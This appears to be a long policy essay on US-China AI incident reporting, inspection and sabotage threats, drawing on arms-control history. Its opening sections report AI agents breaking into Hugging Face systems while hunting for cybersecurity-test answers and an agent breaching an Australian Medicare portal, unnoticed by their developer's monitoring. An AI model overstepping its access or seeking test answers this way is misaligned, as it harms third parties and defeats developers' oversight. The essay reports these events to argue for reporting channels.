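Incident reports reveal more than standards do, and a government has to send them when it knows least about what happened. OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026 while looking for answers to a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an "agentic attacker" and said the company had contacted the police and other law enforcement agencies. Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the agents and naturally assumed that somebody had sent them.

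OpenAI did not know either. According to its later technical report, it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a security alert on 19 July, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files that the agents had stored. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

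Only OpenAI could have admitted through an incident channel that its agents were responsible, but for a week after the intrusion ended it did not know what they had done. It had missed earlier signs. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that an internal team saw unauthorised internet access in late May, and that the leaders handling a related security incident in July did not understand the significance of the agents' communication with one another. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

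Suppose the agents had broken into a Chinese platform instead. Investigators there would have found skilled, coordinated intruders exploiting previously unknown software flaws, and the name of an American company's server. They would also have known of American press reports such as a June story, cited in Imran Khalid's *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), that the National Security Agency was preparing Anthropic's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations. If Washington had also declared a policy of sabotaging Chinese AI, a week of American silence would have looked very much like guilt.

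A belated explanation might not have helped, because an escaped test agent would be an excellent cover story for sabotage. Under a sabotage doctrine, even a true report of an accident would be hard to believe. This problem is separate from the risk that a report helps an attacker, and it hurts both sides, because the victim also loses a way to learn that it isn't under attack.

OpenAI and Hugging Face could confirm each other's accounts of what had happened without relying on trust, because their records matched. Governments could check an accident report in the same way if companies kept good records. Khalid wants the United States and China to agree on what AI companies must detect, log and report, and on what each government should do when an AI system does something that neither government ordered.

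The investigation relied on GLM-5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. Xiao regards the episode as a sign of how important international cooperation is when AI fails unexpectedly. It is weaker evidence for cooperation than Xiao suggests, because Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines and did not need anyone in China to do anything.

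Either country could have the next accident to report. The German Marshall Fund lists incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and from the Chinese company Moonshot, acted outside the limits of their tests. This shared risk helps the case for a channel for reporting incidents, because a government has a reason to be patient with the other side's accidents if it expects to need the same patience for its own.

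### Late notice to a friendly country

Incident reporting can also fail between parties that have little suspicion of each other. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, though investigators have found no evidence that it reached personal information.

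Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, it emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the responsible agency, to report a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email arrived.

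News of the breach took 92 days to reach the Australian prime minister's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. The remaining nine days passed within the Australian government. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "unacceptable" and criticised both the delay and the use of a general mailbox.

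Slow detection and a message sent to a badly chosen inbox explain much of this. Fear of sabotage explains none of it, since Australia is an American ally. Fear of punishment may matter more next time. According to Coker, Albanese sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. That is a reasonable response to a breach of government systems, but it also gives the next company a reason to consult its lawyers before it notifies anyone.

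A report from an American company to a Chinese victim would probably go through more intermediaries. The company would tell an American agency, which would tell a Chinese agency, which would have to find whoever ran the affected system. Xiao calls part of the difficulty an "expertise-authority gap", because companies and universities hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments have the authority to manage a crisis.

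### Ships, reactors and telephones

American and Soviet warships used to harass each other, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. In the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, the two countries promised to keep their ships at a safe distance, stop simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other, and signal their intentions. Their navies also agreed to exchange information about collisions and review the agreement every year. The agreement did not limit how many ships either country built or where they could sail.

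The 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea needed little trust, because each captain could see whether the other was obeying the rules, and following them exposed no secrets. Naval officers handled complaints among themselves, which kept most disputes out of politics. An American government commission on AI later suggested a similar agreement for autonomous systems, and Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, has praised the 1972 agreement as a model for managing US–China competition (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). The comparison works best for drones and ships, where a captain can see, for example, a gun turning towards him. It works less well for software agents, because nobody can tell from outside who sent one or why.

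Nuclear accidents are a closer match for an AI system that crosses a border by mistake. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government did not tell other countries until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to warn others when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect another country's safety. Each member names a contact point that must be available at all times. A state can send information directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and can mark it as confidential. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.

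The convention mainly covers accidents that a government gains little by hiding. Other countries can detect fallout, so a government that hides a large release is likely to be found out. Reporting the release also gives a country that has already measured the radiation little information it could use in an attack. An AI agent that breaks into foreign systems leaves traces there too, but a fault that stays inside a laboratory does not, and describing it may show a rival exactly where the laboratory is weak.

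Hotlines have a more mixed record. Ruhl describes how slow diplomacy was before the first one opened in 1963. The Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent messages by telegraph, and the ambassador recalled hoping that the messenger would not stop to talk to a girl. A second agreement, in 1971, committed Washington and Moscow to tell each other about nuclear weapons accidents that might be mistaken for an attack. It also covered unidentified objects detected by their missile warning systems, so either government could ask about something alarming that it had not caused.

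The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their militaries since 2008. The military hotline appears to have helped in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley reportedly used the hotline to promise his counterpart that none was coming. But in 2001, after a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided, the American ambassador could not reach Chinese officials for hours. In 2023, China did not answer American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Ruhl warns that most crisis calls are secret, so nobody can be very confident about how often hotlines work.

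Analysts usually give two explanations for the silence. Chinese officers may not be allowed to speak before the political leadership has decided what to say. Beijing also suspects that a reliable hotline would make American patrols near its coast less risky and therefore more frequent. The second explanation also applies to AI. If Washington had a sabotage doctrine, it could use an incident channel to help calm Beijing after an act of sabotage, and a Chinese official might refuse to answer for that reason alone.

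Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. They propose a standing dialogue modelled on the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea and in the air, which began in 1998. They argue that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The record partly supports this. Beijing cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them in 2024. The talks survived the dispute, but they were suspended when a collision would have been most dangerous.

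### Designing an incident channel

The channel the two governments agreed to in September 2026 still has no published rules. Officials would have to decide in advance which incidents are serious enough to report, because after an incident each side would have an interest in the answer.

The 1986 convention suggests a threshold based on effects abroad. A government would have to report when it knew, or had good reason to suspect, that an AI system under its jurisdiction had entered, damaged or taken data from systems in the other country without permission. Either government could apply this rule without deciding whether a model was superintelligent or what its developer had intended. The rule would have covered an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face if the victim had been Chinese. It would not cover an agent that escaped its controls but stayed inside a Chinese laboratory, the kind of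 accident a government would be least willing to report.

Severity is harder to define. The Medicare portal held non-sensitive information, so a rule limited to threats to national security might have excluded a breach that became a national scandal. A very low threshold would fill the channel with trivial reports and make an urgent one easier to miss. It would help to send immediate warnings of intrusions into hospitals, power grids, military networks or AI developers, and periodic summaries of the rest. Godek and Elmgren similarly separate notification of incidents from the routine exchange of information, and add a joint review after each incident.

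Governments should also be able to use the channel to ask questions. In July the victim had the evidence first, and the company responsible recognised its own part only when the two compared records. A Chinese agency that found an American server name in its logs could ask Washington whether anyone recognised it, and Washington could ask the handful of American companies able to build such agents. Asking would tell a real attacker what the victim had noticed, but an early, limited question is still safer than guessing for a week.

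Reporting deadlines should start when a company first suspects an intrusion, because confirming one may take weeks. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered the alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. No government will pass a message to a rival that fast, but the United States and China could both require their companies to report a suspected foreign intrusion within hours and correct the details later.

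Xiao would begin with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies and build formal crisis communications from there. The people on duty would need authority to acknowledge a message and begin a technical check without waiting for a political decision. The older lines seem to have failed at this step. Regular test messages would show whether anyone was answering. Companies also need a quick way to make contact. The United States floated the idea that AI laboratories in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). Direct contact would save time, as it did between OpenAI and Hugging Face, but it would be awkward while Washington accuses Chinese laboratories of copying American models.

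Limits on how reports can be used matter most to a government that fears sabotage. In the trust game, a government with p at 0.6 will report only if it would lose less than half a point by being the only one to report. A promise not to misuse reports would reduce that loss only as far as the reporting government believed it. Leaving out dangerous details reduces it more reliably. A first warning need only cover which systems the agent touched, when, what traces it left and whether it is still running. The victim needs those facts to defend itself and can check most of them in its own records. It does not need to know how the model was trained, where the developer's other data centres are or which safeguards failed.

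Each side could report more fully as it saw how the other treated its reports. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* recommends this sequence for the wider talks, starting with exchanges of information that demand little of either side and building up to technical and political cooperation. Each warning that brought help instead of punishment would raise p a little. A betrayal would probably lower p by much more, so the early reports should be ones that neither government could gain much by exploiting.

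Some promises about how reports are used would still be worth making, because each government would notice if the other openly broke them. Both could agree not to cite a report as grounds for sanctions, export controls or prosecution, though they could still act on evidence obtained elsewhere. A government with a sabotage doctrine would have to go further and declare that a reported accident would never count as crossing its red line. Its rival could not see how it chose its targets, but would know if it publicly cited a report to justify an attack. The rival would then be unlikely to send another report.

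## Verification when an inspector could help a saboteur

A government can leave sensitive details out of an incident report, but it has much less control over what an inspector sees. To confirm that a Chinese data centre was not training a forbidden model, American inspectors might need to know how many chips it held, how much power they drew and what kind of computations they were running. A saboteur would want the same information, as well as the location of the cooling plant.

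Political scientists call this problem the transparency–security trade-off. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard it as the main obstacle to arms control. In their account, states often refuse inspections because inspectors would learn things that could help the other side win a war. They consider fear of cheating, the usual explanation for arms races, incomplete because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could allow inspections.

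### Two tests for an inspected agreement

In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement has to be transparent enough that cheating is not worthwhile, and secure enough that the inspecting state would not do better by using what it has learned to attack or to build up its own arms.

The model treats cheating as a gamble. Suppose a secret project has a chance s of succeeding before anyone stops it. Success would leave the cheater better off by W than keeping the agreement, and getting caught would leave it worse off by L. Inspectors catch an unfinished project with probability d. Ignoring the cost of the project and the lower value of distant rewards, cheating does not pay as long as

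s × W ≤ (1 − s) × d × L

With invented values of s = 0.2, W = 24 and L = 10, the left side is 4.8 and the right side is 8d, so inspectors must catch at least 60 per cent of cheating. If faster technical progress raised s to 0.25, they would have to catch at least 80 per cent.

Security can be scored on a similar scale. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each level of inspection has an exposure score, and that above a score of 4 the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement.

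| Level of inspection | Cheating detected | Cost in exposure | Cost under a sabotage threat | Cost under a threat, with a privacy-preserving method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 30% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle | 70% | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Intrusive | 95% | 8 | 16 | 8 |

Without a threat of sabotage, only the middle level of inspection works. Light inspection is safe but misses most cheating, and intrusive inspection reveals too much. If a threat doubles the harm from what inspectors learn, no level works, because the harm at the middle level rises from 3 to 6. A method that halves what inspectors learn beyond whether a country is complying brings that harm back to 3 and makes an agreement possible again.

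The doubling is the most doubtful assumption. A threat affects only how likely someone is to use what inspectors see against the inspected state, and that likelihood depends on the information. An attacker who already has satellite pictures of a building would gain little from knowing how many chips it holds, but would gain more from a plan of its backup power supply.

The trade-off also varies with the technology. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and needs a few large plants, which inspectors can watch without seeing much else. Weapons work is quick and small in scale, and could be done on many military bases, so inspectors would have to enter places where a state keeps other secrets. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) distinguish two features of technologies with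 both civilian and military uses: how easily an outsider can tell the uses apart, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. AI looks difficult on both counts. The same chips can train a chatbot or a hacking tool, and the building that holds them may also hold a bank's records and a company's trade secrets.

### Battleships and missiles

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to what spies could see. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so countries could count battleships without inspectors. An aircraft factory could switch quickly from airliners to bombers, and checking it would have required visits. Britain resisted such visits partly to hide its dangerously low stocks of war material, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called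 the "bareness of the cupboard".

Satellites can see the largest AI data centres and their power lines, so a limit on their number or size, like a limit on battleships, might need few inspections. Verifying a limit on what they compute is much closer to the problem of inspecting an aircraft factory.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that negotiators can ease the trade-off. The missiles moved on trucks, so satellites could not reliably count them. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors would have learned about stealth technology and radar. In the second round, the United States asked for access to only one missile factory. It also devised a sensor that could detect whether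 a missile leaving the factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

Better equipment was one reason, but Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Vaynman argues in a later book that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make rivals willing to risk intensive verification, and Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985. AI researchers who hope that a clever monitoring device will make an agreement possible will probably also need a favourable change of leadership.

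### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and sent inspectors to check. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. But it kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials concluded that it was still hiding weapons.

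Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, think Saddam Hussein was mainly protecting himself. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents to overthrow him at the time. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, also guarded him. Nearly all the visits Iraq blocked involved places like these. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

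The trade-off explains Iraq's later obstruction of inspectors better than its earlier obstruction. Iraq concealed most of its biological weapons programme for years after the war, and inspectors learned of it only when Saddam's son-in-law defected. So Coe and Vaynman go too far when they claim that only the trade-off gave Iraq a reason to turn away intrusive inspectors. A government that meant to restart its programmes also had reason to keep inspectors away from its scientists and files.

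But the case shows that espionage can make inspections less useful to the inspecting side as well. Once a government has good grounds to think that inspectors are helping its enemies, it may refuse them whether or not it is guilty, so its refusal is weak evidence either way. Washington treated Iraq's refusals as strong evidence of guilt, which contributed to the 2003 war.

The United States also made its hostility official in October 1998, when President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which declared support for removing Saddam from power. This is probably the nearest precedent for combining inspections with a public sabotage doctrine. Iraq had already cut back its cooperation in August, so the law did not cause the breakdown, but it gave Saddam one more reason to think that honest compliance would gain him nothing. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British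 aircraft bombed Iraq, and none returned for almost four years.

### Iran after the attacks of June 2025

Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors into reactors and centrifuge plants but gave them no comparable access to military bases. In their view, easy access to the bases might have given the United States targets for a future war. They cite a 2015 newspaper article by Austin Long, "If You Really Want to Bomb Iran, Take the Deal".

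Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined in. Iran has not let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) into the damaged sites since, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The agency's guidelines call for a check every month, but it has been unable to verify what happened to Iran's stock of near-weapons-grade uranium. It puts the stock at 440.9 kilograms, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

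The attackers lost information too. Shortly before the bombing, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began and had to cancel. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was making "persistent, explicit, and public threats" of further attacks. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and insisted that nobody should disclose or exploit what inspectors learned. At the agency's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). According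 to the Iranian state outlet PressTV, Iran's ambassador replied that blaming his country for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

Iran has an obvious interest in that explanation, and its relations with inspectors were deteriorating long before June 2025. The United States left the nuclear deal in 2018 and restored sanctions. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the agreement that gave inspectors access to undeclared sites at short notice. In 2022 it removed many of the agency's cameras, and in 2023 it barred several experienced inspectors. Sanctions disputes and criticism from the agency's board explain much of this. Iran may also want to keep the world uncertain about its uranium to gain bargaining power.

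Sabotage contributed even to that earlier decline. Iran's parliament ordered the 2021 cut within days of the killing of a leading nuclear scientist, for which Iran blamed Israel, though the same law also demanded relief from sanctions. In June 2021 an attack damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and destroyed one of the agency's cameras. Iran did not let the agency replace its cameras there until December, and Iranian officials suggested that the saboteurs might have used the cameras, which the agency rejected.

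The 2025 attacks still made a large difference of their own. Despite these disputes, inspectors had kept visiting the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow until that June, but they could not visit them after the attacks. They have still visited the undamaged nuclear power station at Bushehr, most recently from 12 to 15 September 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that this was the only place they inspected in the latest quarter. This contrast suggests that the attacks ended access to the enrichment plants, but doesn't prove it, because Bushehr runs on low-enriched Russian fuel and Iran has little to hide there.

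The most plausible reading is that politics had already weakened inspection before the attacks ended it where it mattered most. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation". Iran says it will resume full inspections once conditions permit, and the agency has suggested gradual, technical steps towards that. By late November, neither Iran's promise nor the agency's proposal had led to inspectors regaining access to a bombed site.

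Iran's experience is only a rough guide to the effects of threats alone, because Iran was actually attacked. It does show that a state may refuse inspectors after an attack despite a legal duty to accept them, even when the inspectors come from a UN agency and the state is much weaker than its attackers. China would be in a far better position than Iran to refuse.

### Chips that report their location

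The United States and China have no AI agreement to verify, but they have already argued over a technology that such an agreement might use. American lawmakers want to know where advanced chips go after export, because smugglers have been moving them to China.

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a signal, or ping, from a server whose position is known. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second of the ping being sent, the signal travelled at most about 300 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within about 150 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make it seem closer.

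*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that pings are the most practical method when combined with physical inspections to follow up leads. It expects pings to make smuggling more expensive, but warns that they have significant shortcomings that policymakers have paid too little attention to.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some such check on exported AI chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Laiba Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lets the Commerce Department choose among several methods, including pings and periodic audits. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, sensibly argues that periodic audits give a smuggler time to move the chips first, so inspectors should come at random or at very short notice. That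 would make the audits better at catching cheats but, given the trade-off, harder for an honest owner to accept.

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to explain alleged back doors in a chip it sold in China. A back door is a hidden way in that might let an outsider spy on the chip or switch it off. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, American calls for location checks prompted the summons. Nvidia denied the charge. The following week, Export Compliance Daily (2025) quoted the company as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them too.

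The American bill would not require kill switches, and software experts told Reuters that a chip can report its location without becoming less secure, according to The Decoder. But a Chinese engineer who has only the finished chip and its encrypted software would find it hard to confirm that the location check does nothing else. China therefore has to rely on the word of an American company that must obey American law. A declared American policy of sabotaging Chinese AI would give China less reason to trust that company.

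MAIM had appeared earlier in 2025, but it seems to have had nothing to do with the summons. Export controls and ordinary fear of espionage are enough to explain it. The episode supports the view that the wider rivalry harms cooperation most, and it shows that even a small sabotage threat could make things worse.

In the United States, location checks have moved closer to becoming routine. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that Nvidia had built a tool that uses time delays to indicate which country a chip is in, and at first planned to make it optional. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, for companies outside the United States that rent out AI computing. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

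In public, the industry is more cautious. Its trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in private that they could do the tracking. The bill is one of three on chip security that senators may add to the annual defence act. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) notes that on 3 December Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of bills to restrict chip sales to China, but Congress had not yet settled the act's final text. On the Chinese side, no published finding has settled whether the alleged back doors exist.

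### Ways to check an AI agreement

Verifying an AI agreement would require more than knowing where chips are. The agreement might limit how many chips a country gathers in one place, how much computing goes into a single model, or what the chips are used for. Each of these limits requires closer inspection to verify than the one before.

*Counting chips from outside* needs no permission. Satellites can photograph data centres, and analysts can estimate the number of chips from the power and cooling a site uses. This gives a saboteur no information that a competent spy agency doesn't already have. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible methods, warns that sites with a mix of chips are difficult to assess. Older chips use more power for the same work, and many data centres also hold other kinds of chips. The method can already find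 a giant data centre, but it can't show what the centre is training.

The next step up is *watching the gates*, in which both countries would monitor the entrances of a declared data centre and record every AI chip that went in or out. The survey rates this as highly feasible within two years and cites nuclear arms control as the precedent. Inspectors would learn how many chips the site had and how fast it was growing. They would not need to go near the machines, so a government worried about sabotage might accept this fairly easily.

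*Cameras indoors* could show whether anyone was adding, removing or altering chips. Data centres already have cameras, but a suspicious rival would probably want to install its own, and those might also record cables, locks and cooling pipes. The survey recommends pointing them at the chips. The inspected state would still want to examine each camera before it was installed, which raises the same problem as at Karaj.

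Sensors on power, heat and network traffic could help distinguish the training of a large model from everyday work such as answering users' questions. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes them, along with tamper-proof cameras and on-site inspectors. A live feed from such sensors would show a rival when a big training run was under way, which is when sabotage would do the most harm. A summary sent a month later would work nearly as well for checking a yearly limit on computing and be much less useful to an attacker. But detection would be slower, and a cheat who needed only a few weeks could finish before the summary arrived.

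*Checks built into the chip* could in principle report what it is computing, or refuse forbidden work. Only location checks are already in wide commercial use. The draft treaty goes much further and includes remote deactivation, which would let its Executive Council disable chips if inspectors could not verify compliance. This kill switch would serve enforcement as long as both governments controlled it, but it would be ideal for sabotage if either government or a hacker could operate it alone. The draft suggests adding such features to the many existing chips that lack them, and says that its technical body would lead research on better methods. Where no method gives enough assurance, the owner would have to turn the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off. That fallback would be very expensive for the owner, and the need for it shows how immature the technology is.

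*Sealed records* are a less intrusive way to check the work itself. A developer would save snapshots of a model during training and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each one, which reveals nothing about the snapshot's contents but changes if anybody alters the file. Inspectors would later pick a few snapshots at random, and a computer in a guarded room would repeat that stretch of the training and report only whether the results matched. This would confirm that the declared work was genuine without showing inspectors the model. Sealed records are further from use than gates and cameras because inspectors would still need another way to find undeclared chips, and because repeating calculations exactly across thousands of chips is hard.

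*Jointly built equipment* addresses the suspicion that a monitoring device is a spying device. Britain and Norway tried this for nuclear weapons from 2007. Their scientists jointly built a detector that measured an object's radiation and showed only a green or a red light, depending on whether the object matched its description. For AI, American and Chinese engineers could design a sensor together and make several identical copies. One side would choose at random which copy to install, and the other would take the rest apart to look for hidden functions. The principle is sound, but Britain and Norway tried it as allies, not rivals. A device that measured AI work would also be much more complicated than a radiation detector, with more places to hide something, and it would depend on chips made by one of the two rivals or its partners.

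Sealed records and joint equipment are the closest to the method in the invented example that halves the harm from exposure, but they are also the least mature. The methods that are nearly ready reveal either too little about what the chips are doing or a good deal about the building. So the two countries could probably verify a limit on the number of chips within a few years, but verifying a ban on an intelligence recursion, MAIM's clearest red line, would take methods that nobody has yet shown to work between rivals.

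Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector, which would see everything but tell the other side only whether the inspected state was complying. This works only if both states trust the inspector and neither can plant spies in it, and the UN teams in Iraq failed to meet the second condition. Neutrality is hard to arrange even for location checks. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the servers, but the US Commerce Department would certify that party, which suits export controls but would do little to reassure Beijing.

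### Whether threats can reduce the need for inspection

Hendrycks and his co-authors would object that this argument treats visibility only as a danger to the inspected state. MAIM calls for verification because visibility also makes restraint enforceable.

They have a stronger argument, based on the formula for cheating. Suppose the threat of sabotage makes getting caught worse, so that L rises from 10 to 15. The right side of the formula becomes 12d, and inspectors need to catch only 40 per cent of cheating instead of 60. A lighter inspection that caught half of all cheating and did 2 units of harm through exposure would then pass both tests, even after the threat doubled that harm to 4. The threat makes each visit more dangerous, but it also lets the two countries rely on less intrusive ones. Which effect is larger depends on whether a suitable light inspection exists, and for AI the gate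 monitors are a reasonable candidate.

The argument depends on sabotage being used only against states that cheat. If a state expects to be attacked even when it complies, the threat does not deter it from cheating, and inspections still leave it exposed. Saddam Hussein, for example, had good reason to believe that Washington would keep trying to remove him whether or not he disarmed.

A government could try to meet this objection by promising never to sabotage a site that was open to inspectors. That promise would be hard to believe after what happened in Iran, where inspectors were still visiting Natanz and Fordow when the bombing began. A supporter of deterrence could reply that Iran was not an honest state in good standing, since the IAEA's board had declared it in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked. But that sequence would also worry a Chinese official,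 because it suggests that bombing can follow an unfavourable finding by inspectors within a day. Iran has accused the agency of preparing the way for the attack.

Under an AI agreement enforced by threats of sabotage, a finding could lead to an attack, so both governments would fight over every finding and inspectors might hesitate to report a minor breach. Fixed steps between a finding and any use of force would help, such as a deadline for an explanation, a second inspection and a supervised pause in the suspect work. Even after a justified attack, the attacker could lose track of what remained. Seventeen months after the bombing, the IAEA could not say where Iran's uranium was, and a state that had sabotaged a rival's largest data centre might know as little about where the surviving chips had gone.

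## What biological weapons diplomacy shows

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors, so each government has to judge whether the others are complying. Over the past century governments have threatened to use these weapons, renounced them in public and built them in secret. Their rivals' reactions give some idea of whether an open threat to sabotage AI would do more harm than sabotage that nobody admits to.

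### A threat in 1938 and a renunciation in 1969

In February 1938 the Soviet defence chief, Kliment Voroshilov, announced that if enemies used poison gas or bacteria against the Soviet Union, it was "fully prepared" to use them too. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reports that the Kremlin's civilian leaders considered this a gross indiscretion because they wanted the world to think that only capitalist states had such weapons. The threat did no visible harm to diplomacy, but hardly any biological arms control existed at the time. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned only the use of biological weapons, and many members reserved the right to reply in kind.

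President Nixon took the opposite course on 25 November 1969, when he announced that the United States would end its offensive biological programme. The Army destroyed its stocks while American and foreign journalists watched, and former weapons laboratories switched to cancer research.

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. Until then, diplomats had always discussed them together with chemical weapons. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then helped the United States settle the final text. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, notes that the two countries cut the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975.

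Nixon's announcement probably helped, since the United States could hardly have promoted a ban on weapons it was still making. But Britain had proposed its draft a few months before Nixon spoke, and Nixon was giving up little. According to Zilinskas, Washington had concluded that biological weapons "lacked military usefulness", and it kept its nuclear arsenal. A government that thought sabotage was its best protection against a rival's superintelligence would find it much harder to renounce.

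### The Soviet programme behind the treaty

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Together, the programme's reserve factories could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

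Ambition inside the Soviet system explains much of this. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist, wanted the state to invest in genetic engineering. He reportedly said that party leaders would not pay for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme, had to defend it to colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Both men could argue that the Americans were still secretly working on biological weapons.

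Nixon's renunciation did little to weaken that argument. In August 1972 four Soviet officials toured former American weapons laboratories, and their leader, the health minister, complained of the visit's "superficiality". The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the United States had never ended its own. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known this was false. But military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to win money for new weapons, so the best-informed people had little reason to report that the American programme had ended.

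Soviet officers may also have misread what Americans published. In 1970 a US Army journal ran an article called "Ethnic Weapons", about agents that might harm only some races. A Soviet journal would rarely have printed such an article without official approval, and Zilinskas suspects that Soviet officers assumed the same of an American one, though no Soviet document confirms this. A Chinese official could make the same mistake about an American analyst's proposal to sabotage Chinese AI. The news site Guancha could tell a think tank from a government, but a security service that wanted a bigger budget might choose to ignore the difference.

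### False messages from American agencies

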